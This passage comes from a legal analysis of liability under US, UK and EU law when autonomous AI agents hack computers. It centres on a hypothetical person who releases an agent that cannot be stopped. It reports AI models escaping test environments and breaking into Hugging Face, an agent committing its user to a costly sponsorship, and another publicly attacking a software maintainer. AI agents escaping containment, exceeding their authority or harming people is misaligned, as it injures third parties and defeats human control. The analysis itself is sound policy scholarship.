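
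Nobody at these companies is known to have told an agent to attack an outsider, so the incidents are a good test of whether hacking law requires someone to have wanted the break-in.

### The argument that recklessness is already enough

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, argued in August 2026 that existing law may be adequate because (B) "already contains a built-in recklessness standard". They say a company could be consciously disregarding a known risk if it disables a capable model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it some connection to the internet. By that reasoning, the case for recklessness would be even stronger against someone who releases an agent with no safeguards and an unrestricted connection.

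But the recklessness standard applies only to the damage, and the access itself must be intentional. Cohen and colleagues quote this requirement but do not explain how a company that tried to keep its models inside a test environment could have intended them to enter Hugging Face. They acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

They rely on Morris's case and on *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case in which a car owner alleged that a remote software update had damaged his car. The court found that he had adequately alleged the necessary intent. Both defendants wanted their software to reach the computers it reached: Morris wrote routines for breaking in, and Porsche meant to send its customers an update. The cases support liability for unintended damage, but they don't show that a person who only risks his software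 accessing a computer does so intentionally.

Michael Zweiback, who formerly led a cybercrime section in the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, also commented on the incidents. He told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". Kiran Raj, a former senior department official, was more doubtful. He said that even if an agent acts intentionally, its intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

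*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, would not consider a charge under the current statute. Department policy supports his caution. It requires prosecutors to be ready to show that the defendant knew, when he acted, the facts that made his access unauthorized. The man in the example acted when he started the agent, and at that time he knew nothing about the 400 computers it would enter. The policy does not bind judges, but they never hear the cases that prosecutors decline.

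The doubters' reading of the text is better, but their comments are about companies that tried to contain their agents. The comments therefore do not show that prosecutors would decline to charge someone who deliberately released one.

### Whether repeated incidents amount to knowledge

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in AI governance, replies to the doubters in Johnson's article. He argues that only the first company whose agents broke out could say it didn't know they might. After several such incidents, he says, it is hard to deny that another one is at least "knowing".

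Kajunju's argument is good support for a finding of recklessness, since a person must be aware of a risk to consciously disregard it. It is weaker support for a finding of knowledge, which under the *Model Penal Code* requires practical certainty. If an agent breaks into somebody's computer in 5% of launches, a person who launches it once takes a 5% risk, which may be reckless but is far from certainty.

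If he launches the agent 100 times independently, the chance that at least one agent breaks in rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. He would be practically certain that some agent would break into some computer, although he could not say which. An agent that copies itself could raise the odds in the same way after a single launch. A court would still have to decide whether near-certainty about an unknown victim is enough for an offence that requires intentional access. The 1986 committee's phrase "conscious objective" suggests that it is not.

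Prosecutors might also accuse a releaser of wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one already suspects. Alston & Bird suggest that this doctrine could matter when an organisation deploys capable agents and avoids asking how they do their work. It also seems to fit someone who throws away the password to his agent's server so that he never has to see what it does. But in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the person must both believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, and that recklessness is not enough. Wilful blindness also substitutes for knowledge, so it does not obviously satisfy a requirement of intent. And no break-in had happened when the man launched the agent, so at most he could have been blind to its tendency to break into things.

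### How a knowing release differs from an escape

OpenAI knew that its models could hack, because it was measuring how well they did so, but it could point in its favour to the barriers it had built to contain them. The man in the example built no barriers, though he may have known little about what his agent could do, which could also count in his favour.

That difference matters most for recklessness. A company can show a jury its test environment, its risk assessment and the names of those who approved the test, and Cohen and colleagues advise companies to keep such records for this reason. Someone who knowingly releases an uncontrolled agent has no comparable evidence, because he chose to give up control. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security executive at the software company Ivanti, compared weak safeguards to owning a tiger and not locking its cage, though he was unsure how far the comparison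 fits the companies' models. It is a better fit for someone who deliberately lets an agent loose.

Alston & Bird divide autonomous hacking into three scenarios: the user orders the hack, the user gives a broad instruction that leads to one, or the agent does something nobody could reasonably have anticipated. The first is plainly criminal, and the third is very hard to prosecute. The July escapes are closest to the third, while the man's instruction to earn money and keep running fits the second. In that scenario, Alston & Bird expect the argument to depend on whether the hack was foreseeable enough that launching the agent counts as knowing participation.

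This relies on foreseeability more than the statute allows. A person can be negligent if a break-in was foreseeable, and may be reckless if he actually foresaw it, without having intended it. Someone who releases an agent can therefore be more blameworthy than any of the AI companies and just as hard to convict under (B).

### Enforcement priorities

On June 2, 2026, before any of these incidents became public, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI "to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization", including by employing AI agents. The order makes prosecution more likely where the conduct is already a crime, but it cannot add an offence to the statute, so it does not criminalize recklessness as to access.

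FBI Director Kash Patel described a narrower focus. He told Senator Josh Hawley at a congressional hearing in September that the bureau needed to use its resources on people who create models that go rogue "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act", Tucker reports. He added that the authorities could not punish people for lawfully creating something that a criminal later altered and spread. Attorney General Todd Blanche was less specific, promising to investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks the criminal law.

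Patel was answering a question, not issuing a formal policy. But if the FBI took the same approach to people who run agents, it would pursue those who want to cause harm, but not careless experimenters or most profit-seekers. That approach would also reassure publishers of open-weight models, though the man in the example did not create a model.

Uncertainty about the law weakens deterrence even if some prosecutor would eventually try the case. If the man put the chance of a court accepting the recklessness theory at one in five, the authorities would have to catch and try him more than 20% of the time to deter him, up from 4% if the law were clear.

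### The British offence

Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which applies throughout the United Kingdom, covers anyone who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knows at the time that it is unauthorised, and either intends to impair the computer's operation or is reckless about whether the act will do so. Impairing a program, making data unreliable and blocking access to programs or data also count. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant meant to enter a computer. The maximum sentence is ten years, twice the American maximum for a first offence of reckless damage.

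Section 3 also says that doing an act includes causing it to be done, so prosecutors could treat the agent's acts as acts the man caused. His recklessness need not concern any particular computer, so it would not matter that he had never heard of the 400 businesses.

The requirement that he know the act is unauthorised is harder to meet. The only act he performed himself was starting the agent on servers he was entitled to use. Prosecutors could reply that he knew no business had given his agent permission to break in. He could answer that knowing a break-in would be unauthorised is different from knowing that he was causing one. English judges could reasonably accept either argument.

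The gap looks smaller in the British offence than in American law. Someone who is practically certain that his agents will break into computers has a good chance of meeting a requirement of knowledge, but might escape an American requirement of intent. Parliament added section 3ZA in 2015 for acts that cause or risk serious damage, such as loss of life or disruption of essential services. The maximum sentence is 14 years or, in the most serious cases, life. This section too requires the defendant to know that his act is unauthorised.

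British law may be of little use against an American. If some of the 400 businesses were in Britain, British prosecutors could have jurisdiction, but they would need the United States to extradite him. A gap in American law could then protect him from the British charge too, much as the gap in Philippine law helped protect ILOVEYOU's creator from American prosecutors.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

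On September 30, 2026, Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that hacking law could be hard to apply because it requires proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Soon afterwards, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, said in an interview that existing law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it (quoted in Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026).

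The day after the hearing, Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA. According to Hawley's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, the bill would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents.

The standard for developers resembles negligence. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), it covers developers who knew or should have known that their agent could hack and who failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

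Accounts of the standard for operators differ. According to Roll Call, users would be liable if they deployed an agent recklessly. That would cover the man in the example, because prosecutors would no longer have to prove that he meant the agent to enter anyone's computer. According to 葉, operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss. If the operator must know that the agent *will* do damage, the man could again argue that he only knew it might.

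On either account, developers would face a stricter standard than operators. A developer could commit a crime by failing to notice what its agent could do, whereas an operator would have to be aware of at least a risk. This makes some sense for large companies, which have the means to test their products. It is harder to justify when the developer is a volunteer who published some code and the operator deliberately made the agent impossible to stop.

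A crime of reckless deployment would also bring back the problem that led Congress to abandon the 1994 offence, which arguably covered an office worker who passed on an infected file. It could cover the millions of people who now leave agents running while they sleep. Most of them can switch their agents off in the morning, so Congress could exclude them and still cover releasers by limiting the offence to people who knowingly give up that ability.

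The politicians' objections are mostly about competition. Roll Call reports that Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee mostly stressed keeping up with China. The White House prefers existing liability law and voluntary promises, including safety commitments that AI executives signed in September and that Trump called "morally binding", but a person who runs an agent from rented servers hasn't signed them. Bailey raised a legal objection in Johnson's article. He said that laws like the CFAA are supposed to be neutral between technologies, and he was not sure that amending it to cover agents would help.

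Early reports differ on whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on October 1 that they had. A day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote that they planned to. The bill had not changed the law by November 11, when the U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers* listed no amendment to § 1030 since 2020.

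Other proposals from the same weeks focus on civil liability. According to Stanciuc, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft bill in October that would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. As Stanciuc describes it, the draft would not apply to the person who releases an agent. LaCasse reports that Ohm suggested letting victims of agents' attacks sue both developers and deployers under the CFAA, which could apply to that person if "deployers" includes individuals.

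### Treating the agent as an employee

Ohm also told the senators that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like an indictment, complete with a confession, if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The comparison works because American law generally holds a company criminally responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit, a rule called *respondeat superior*.

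Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, summarises a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis based on a similar idea. If a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the law would treat the system's conduct as the company's own. Courts would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Existing offences such as those in the CFAA could then apply without a new statute for AI.

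Treating the AI agent like a human assistant would not help prosecute a lone releaser. Suppose a man hired an assistant, told him to earn money and went away, and the assistant broke into 400 computers. The assistant would be guilty of hacking, but the man generally would not be unless he had wanted or encouraged the break-ins. This is because the rule that makes companies answer for their employees' crimes does not apply in the same way to individuals.

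Diamantis's test could favour a company that knowingly releases an agent. The test depends on control, so the company might argue that it stopped controlling the agent at launch and is no longer responsible for it. Courts could avoid this by asking who controlled the agent when it started. Otherwise, the law would reward companies for giving up control.

Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, has other objections to the proposal. The company's precautions would not affect its guilt, and a pattern of harmful conduct may be hard to prove. METR has described how complex and expensive investigating such a pattern would be. Prosecutors would also still have to match what an AI system did to the elements of an existing crime.

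### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe instead proposes a new offence based on section 199 of Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, a large organisation commits a crime if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

In Slabe's version, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant company had developed and deployed it. Deployment would include internal use as well as public release. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent or knowledge. The company could avoid conviction by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

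This would have made OpenAI's test environment the central issue in a trial over the Hugging Face attack. It suits the man in the example less well, because Slabe designed it for companies and it covers only those who both developed and deployed the system. The man deployed an agent built on somebody else's model. The company that developed and publicly released that model would fit the definition better than he does.

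Legislators could extend the offence to individuals who deploy agents, which would make it unusually well suited to prosecuting people who release uncontrolled ones. Few of them could prove that they had taken reasonable precautions, because they deliberately made their agents impossible to stop. But shifting the burden of proof is easier to justify for a large company, which holds the evidence about its own safeguards, than for a private person facing prison. Slabe describes the offence as negligence with the burden reversed, and defends it partly on the grounds that the company holds that evidence.

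Some American precedent supports punishing individuals on a similar basis. The Supreme Court let the conviction of a senior company officer stand in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), and did so again in *United States v. Park* (1975), for violations that the officers had neither committed nor necessarily known about. An officer could defend himself by showing that he had been powerless to prevent the violation. A releaser might try the same defence, since he was powerless once the agent was running, but it should fail because he chose to give up control.

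Slabe rejects strict criminal liability because the Supreme Court has largely confined it to regulatory offences with modest penalties, and because convicting careful companies would deter useful work. He expects few convictions under his own proposal and hopes mainly to change how companies behave. That hope is reasonable for companies with lawyers, compliance staff and a reputation to protect, but a rarely enforced offence would have much less effect on a lone releaser, who has none of these.

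## Civil liability for the harm a released agent does

The 400 businesses in the running example can sue the man who released the agent without waiting for a prosecutor. They probably cannot sue him for hacking, because the CFAA gives victims a claim only when someone has violated it, and they would have to meet the same requirement of intentional access that would hinder a prosecution. A negligence claim is more promising because it does not depend on his intent.

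Negligence belongs to tort law, which covers most harm that people do to each other outside a contract. In the United States, tort law is mainly state law, made mostly by judges. A negligence claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage the law will compensate. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects these old rules to be the main law governing advanced AI until legislators pass stronger regulation.

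### Whether the man took reasonable care

The breach is the easiest part to prove. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was away, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an off switch and regular checks would have cost the man $1,000 and prevented all $2 million of damage. Leaving them out was negligent if the chance of that damage was more than 0.05% (1,000 / 2,000,000). If they would have prevented only half the damage, the threshold would be 0.1%. Jurors rarely do such sums, but few are likely to think it reasonable to make an agent impossible to stop. An agent can usually earn just as much money with an off switch.

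Proving that an AI company was careless is harder. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, explained in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that claimants would have to find fault with the company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. The industry has not yet agreed on what counts as reasonable safety practice.

### Purely financial loss

The businesses may have more trouble showing that they were owed a duty of care. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American tort law that judges often follow, generally imposes a duty on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm, meaning injury to people or damage to land and tangible objects. But it recognises no general duty to avoid causing purely financial loss by accident.

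Much of each business's $5,000 loss may be purely financial, such as technicians' fees and missed sales. An agent that ruins a machine damages tangible property, but it is less clear whether an agent that scrambles files does. American courts have disagreed about this, mostly in insurance disputes.

California's general rule looks more generous. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) summarises it as holding people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or themselves. But in 2019 the state's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover purely financial losses from the company responsible for a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Those businesses had lost income because residents moved away. The 400 businesses have a stronger argument because the agent entered their own computers and the group of victims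 has a clear limit.

Ramakrishnan proposes that judges extend the duty of care to financial and emotional injury when an AI model acts much as a person would in committing a serious wrong. Breaking into 400 computers would qualify. The article is about companies that develop models, but its reasoning applies at least as well to someone who releases an agent. However, the businesses could not count on a judge to adopt the proposal.

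### Causation and unexpected acts

The agent would not have broken in if the man had never launched it, but the businesses would have to show that his carelessness caused the damage. If they argue that he was careless not to check on the agent, he can answer that it broke into all 400 computers in one night, before a responsible owner would have looked. They would do better to argue that no reasonable person would have launched it with unrestricted internet access and no means of stopping it.

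They must also show that the break-ins were among the risks that made the launch careless. This should not be difficult after the widely reported break-ins of 2026, but it would be harder if the agent had done something stranger. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to arrange a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos and, while its user slept, agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. Another agent reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Its operator had given it broad freedom and had not reviewed the post.

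The legal scholar Anat Lior argues that courts can judge foreseeability in general terms, asking only whether it was foreseeable that an agent might misbehave, not how. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not divide responsibility among the user, the developer and others. The objection matters less when one person chose the instruction, removed the controls and launched the agent.

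Yao would have courts compare the agent's actions with the task its user authorised, relying mainly on the log of their interaction. If the agent drifted from anything the user had endorsed, the developer would bear more of the responsibility. This approach could be too lenient on a releaser. An instruction to earn money and keep running is so broad that it covers almost any profitable act, and a user who refuses to watch an agent should not benefit when it drifts. The log may also be on a server that the releaser can no longer access.

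*Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US government agency NTIA, points out that victims of AI systems often struggle to prove that a system harmed them. Lior told Axios that judges can sometimes infer fault from what happened, for example when a self-driving car runs a red light. Ramakrishnan would similarly let a claim reach the jury without more evidence of carelessness when a model's behaviour closely resembles a crime. Both ideas are more useful against developers, whose mistakes may be hidden in a model's training. The man's carelessness is plain from how he launched the agent, so the businesses mainly have to prove that the agent was his.

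### California's ban on blaming the AI

The man's most natural defence is that the agent acted by itself. California has barred this defence in civil cases since January 1, 2026. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, passed as AB 316, nobody who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may argue that it caused the harm autonomously. The section covers the man because he used the agent, even though he didn't build it.

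The ban may not change the outcome of many cases. The Senate committee's analysis found no defendant who had won with this argument. It cited a failed attempt by Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

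Claimants must still prove every part of their case. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the California Legislature's *AB 316* would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and blame others.

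The man therefore cannot argue that the agent did the damage on its own, but he can argue that no reasonable person would have foreseen what it did. He can also try to shift some of the blame to the developer. Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted", which better describes its likely effect.

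### Abnormally dangerous activities

A negligence claim fails if the harm happened despite reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence law can deal adequately with rogue agents if careful use cannot eliminate the risk to other people.

American law already imposes strict liability for a few activities that stay dangerous however carefully people do them. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, gives the example of blasting with dynamite, which can always throw debris somewhere unexpected. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage.

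Releasing an uncontrolled agent is not in common usage. Many people leave agents running, but they don't normally make them impossible to stop. The man could still argue that negligence law already covers his case, because the danger came from his own carelessness and an off switch would have removed much of it. Judge Richard Posner reasoned this way in 1990 when he refused to hold a chemical manufacturer strictly liable for a leak from a railway car. The businesses could reply that the activity is running an agent that no one can stop, and that nobody can take care once it is running. The outcome would depend on how narrowly the judge defined the activity.

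The risk is easier to establish for a company developing a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). The 2026 break-ins showed that models can escape from companies that are trying to contain them. They don't show that care can't prevent escapes, because Anthropic and Meta blamed misconfigured test environments, which looks like ordinary carelessness. Common usage is a bigger problem for claimants. Few companies train frontier models, but the *Restatement*'s commentary treats power transmission as common even though few companies do it, because it reaches the whole community. A judge could treat widely used AI the same way.

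Both cases must also meet the requirement of physical harm. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied this rule to injuries and property damage, not to financial loss or stolen data, but thinks courts could extend it. Under such a rule, the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the whole sum from either. Porcaro's version would therefore apply to both the man and the company that rented him the servers.

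### Wild animals

The *Restatement* also makes owners of wild animals strictly liable for physical harm the animals cause. It defines wild animals as kinds that have not generally been domesticated and are likely to injure someone unless restrained. Krook relies on a similar British rule in proposing to treat released agents like dangerous animals. American judges could not apply the animal rule directly to software, but they could extend it by analogy.

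An agent with no controls is unrestrained, but most agents are more likely to damage files or waste money than to injure someone. A related rule covers owners who know, or have reason to know, that their animal is abnormally dangerous for its kind. This rule would fit someone who had already seen his agent break into computers. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites an older version of the rule as a parallel, but notes that AI systems can reason in ways that animals cannot.

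The man might also argue that the agent stopped being his when he let it go. Under the earlier *Restatement (Second)*, an owner's strict liability ended once an escaped animal native to the area had returned to the wild. That rule makes sense for a fox that rejoins other foxes, because the neighbourhood is about as dangerous as before, but it fits poorly with an agent that would not exist if the man had not launched it.

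A developer that runs a frontier model on its own machines is more like the keeper of a tiger, and would remain the keeper if the model escaped during a test. The analogy is weaker once the developer has given copies away, because it no longer possesses or controls them.

### Gabriel Weil's case for strict liability

Weil warned in October 2026 that existing law might hold nobody liable for a rogue agent, and argues for strict liability in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review*. The article focuses on companies that develop advanced AI, whose products can harm people who never agreed to the risk. Unless these companies have to pay for that harm, they have too little reason to consider it.

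Weil thinks negligence law will often fail to make AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause. A victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take, but nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so a company could take every known precaution and still cause a disaster. Courts also tend to ask whether a company skipped a particular test or safeguard, and seldom ask whether it should have built or released the system at all.

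Suppose a company expects to earn $10 million by releasing a model that has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and that it has already taken every known precaution. The expected harm is $20 million. Under a negligence rule the company expects to pay nothing, so it releases the model. Under strict liability it would lose $10 million on average, so it waits until it can reduce the risk below 1%. Strict liability also gives it a reason to look for safeguards that a court would not have known to require. The company understands its model better than a jury does, so Weil would rather make it pay for the harm than have a jury judge its choices.

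Weil thinks judges could reach this result by treating the development and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil also suggests that general-purpose models might face a stricter standard than narrow ones, such as those that drive cars. Because some harm could be too large for any company to pay for, Weil would add punitive damages in smaller cases and require insurance.

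The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on advanced AI, argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that victims cannot prove negligence when only the company that made a model has the evidence about its design and training. Courts can order companies to disclose documents, but strict liability would make much of that evidence unnecessary.

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability leaves out benefits a company cannot charge for. If the model in the example would bring other people $50 million in benefits, releasing it would have a net benefit of $40 million (10 + 50 − 20). Under strict liability, the company still would not release it, because the company would pay for all $20 million of the expected harm and receive only $10 million of the benefit. A jury in a negligence case can consider the wider benefits. Weil's supporters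 could answer that governments can subsidise useful models directly, but none of the liability proposals now before Congress includes a subsidy.

Courts may share Ramakrishnan's concern. Calo told Axios that courts were unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if judges considered AI socially useful. Usefulness is not part of the *Restatement (Third)* test, but it is one of six factors in the *Restatement (Second)*, which many states still follow.

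Another objection is that heavy or unpredictable liability would discourage innovation. Yao warns that it could also push companies towards places with weaker laws. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits, under negligence as well as strict liability, gives developers a reason not to investigate their models' dangers or disclose what they find. Governments depend heavily on companies for that information, so Ramakrishnan concludes that liability needs support from regulators or independent experts who can check the companies' work in advance.

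In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that existing law is adequate. He finds that alarm about new technology, from the printing press to the elevator, has repeatedly produced statutes that protected established companies and aged badly, while general rules on fraud, contracts and harm adapted to each invention. This is a good reason to be careful with new statutes, but a weaker argument against strict liability. If judges decided that some uses of AI were abnormally dangerous, they would be adapting an old rule, as Dickinson recommends. He also needs an answer for victims with purely financial losses, whom existing law often leaves uncompensated.

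The objections about benefits and innovation are weak when someone releases an uncontrolled agent. The man expected to make $20,000 for himself, and society would lose almost nothing if people like him kept an off switch. But strict liability would change less in his case, because his negligence is already easy to prove. It would mainly help victims of an agent whose behaviour even a careful person would not have expected.

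### Proposals in the United States

Most liability proposals now under discussion are aimed at developers. The broadest exception is the AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) lists four grounds on which a developer could be liable under the bill: careless design, careless failure to warn, breaking an express promise about the product, and selling a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. The last is a form of strict liability, but the claimant still has to show a defect. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a court could infer a design defect if defects ordinarily cause that kind of incident and other causes did not fully explain it.

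Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* could apply to the man because its definition of a deployer includes anyone who operates an AI system for personal use. The bill would make a deployer liable as a developer if he substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Removing a built-in off switch might count as a substantial modification, but telling an unmodified agent to earn money probably would not count as misuse.

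A deployer could also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. If the man's model came from a company that American courts could not reach, he could be liable for the model's defects even if he had not modified it. But if the developer was solvent and in court, the judge would have to dismiss the man from the case unless he had modified or misused the system. The businesses could still sue him for negligence under state law, which the bill would override only where the two conflicted.

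Trahan announced the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, as a discussion draft, a stage before formal introduction (Targeted News Service). The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Also on October 7, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee announced a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

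The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures. It would make developers who have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run strictly liable for disasters that their frontier models cause. The bill defines a disaster as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness for at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. The man's agent did $2 million of damage, so it would take more than 500 such releases in a year to pass the financial threshold. Even then, the bill would exempt him because it excludes people who merely use or operate a model, though they would remain liable under other laws.

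The Future of Life Institute has also published a companion bill that would make frontier models "products" under existing state law. The bill's summary in the institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) limits liability to frontier developers in one place but includes deployers in another, so it is unclear whether the bill would apply to the man.

Roll Call reports that Paul Ohm, the Georgetown professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, asked Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. That rule would not apply to the man, because he did not develop the model. Ohm also told the senators that state tort law was flexible enough to provide a remedy in many cases, so he sees strict liability as an addition to negligence.

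| Rule or proposal | Who is liable | For what harm | Main defences | Does it reach the man? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California negligence law with AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI carelessly | Injury and property damage; financial loss only sometimes | Reasonable care, causation, foreseeability, other people's fault; not the AI's autonomy | Yes |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and some deployers | Harm to businesses and consumers | Reasonable care for some claims; no defect for others | If he modified or misused the system, or the developer is out of reach |
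| CLAIM Act draft | Developers of AI agents | Harm to third parties | Reasonable care is not a defence | No |
| Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill | Developers of frontier models | Disasters above the thresholds | Neither reasonable care nor the AI's autonomy is a defence | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers and others who supply products commercially | Injury, and damage to private property or data | No defect; a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time | Usually not |

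These proposals would deter AI companies from releasing dangerous models more than they would deter the man from running one. They could still protect the businesses if developers responded by building agents that are harder to run without controls.

### The European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. Judges can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove one.

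The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes agent code for free is so not liable under it, but a company that builds the code into a commercial product can be. The man is not a manufacturer if he only installed other people's software. He might become one if he substantially modified it and used it as part of a business, but a hobbyist who released an agent out of curiosity would not.

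None of this would help the 400 businesses, because only individuals can claim under the directive. The directive also excludes property used solely for work and data used professionally. The businesses would have to rely on each country's ordinary law of fault, which plays much the same role as negligence in the United States.

The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made such claims easier to prove. According to AI Standard of Care's *EU AI Act Liability*, it would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence and presume that someone's breach of AI rules had caused the harm. It would also have covered private users in some circumstances, such as when they had materially interfered with how a system operated. Disabling an agent's off switch seems to fit that description. The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025 because it foresaw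 no agreement among member states, and confirmed the withdrawal that October.

### Lawsuits instead of new rules

*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks have defended the Trump administration's preference for existing liability law over new rules. According to Stanciuc, Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety was to make sure "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". On October 9, 2026, the administration's AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, but did not say what would happen if they failed to.

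This leaves much of the policy to courts that have few precedents. Axios reports that by August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress and a public nuisance. More than a dozen state attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes a case against the chatbot company Character.AI in which the judge let a product liability claim proceed without deciding whether the company was liable. These cases may settle whether software is a product or how much testing is reasonable, but they are less likely to settle what a private person who releases an agent owes to strangers.

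Politicians also disagree about whether developers should be exempt from some claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) contrasts the threat of liability with offers of immunity to companies that accept outside audits and publish information about their systems. Under a milder proposal, California's SB 813 (2025), courts would presume that a developer was not liable if an approved private body had certified its model, but a claimant could rebut this. Such protection could improve companies' behaviour, but it offers no incentive to a releaser who would never apply for an audit.

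Federal recommendations summarised by The Fulcrum include a broader exemption, under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misused their tools, and Congress would avoid open-ended liability. This is hard to reconcile with Bessent's principle that creators should be liable for what they build. A Senate draft from March 2026 would instead expose developers to negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a different draft, which senators were negotiating in September, combined a duty of care for AI companies with a provision overriding state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, that provision could displace AB 316 but leave ordinary negligence law in place.

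Exempting developers from liability for misuse could leave the 400 businesses with no one to sue but the man, who has $50,000. The developer would argue that he misused its model by running it without controls. Arnold, in a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, argues that liability cannot sufficiently deter people who know they are breaking the law, and that developers have much of the control over whether powerful systems reach those people.

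## Releasers who cannot pay damages

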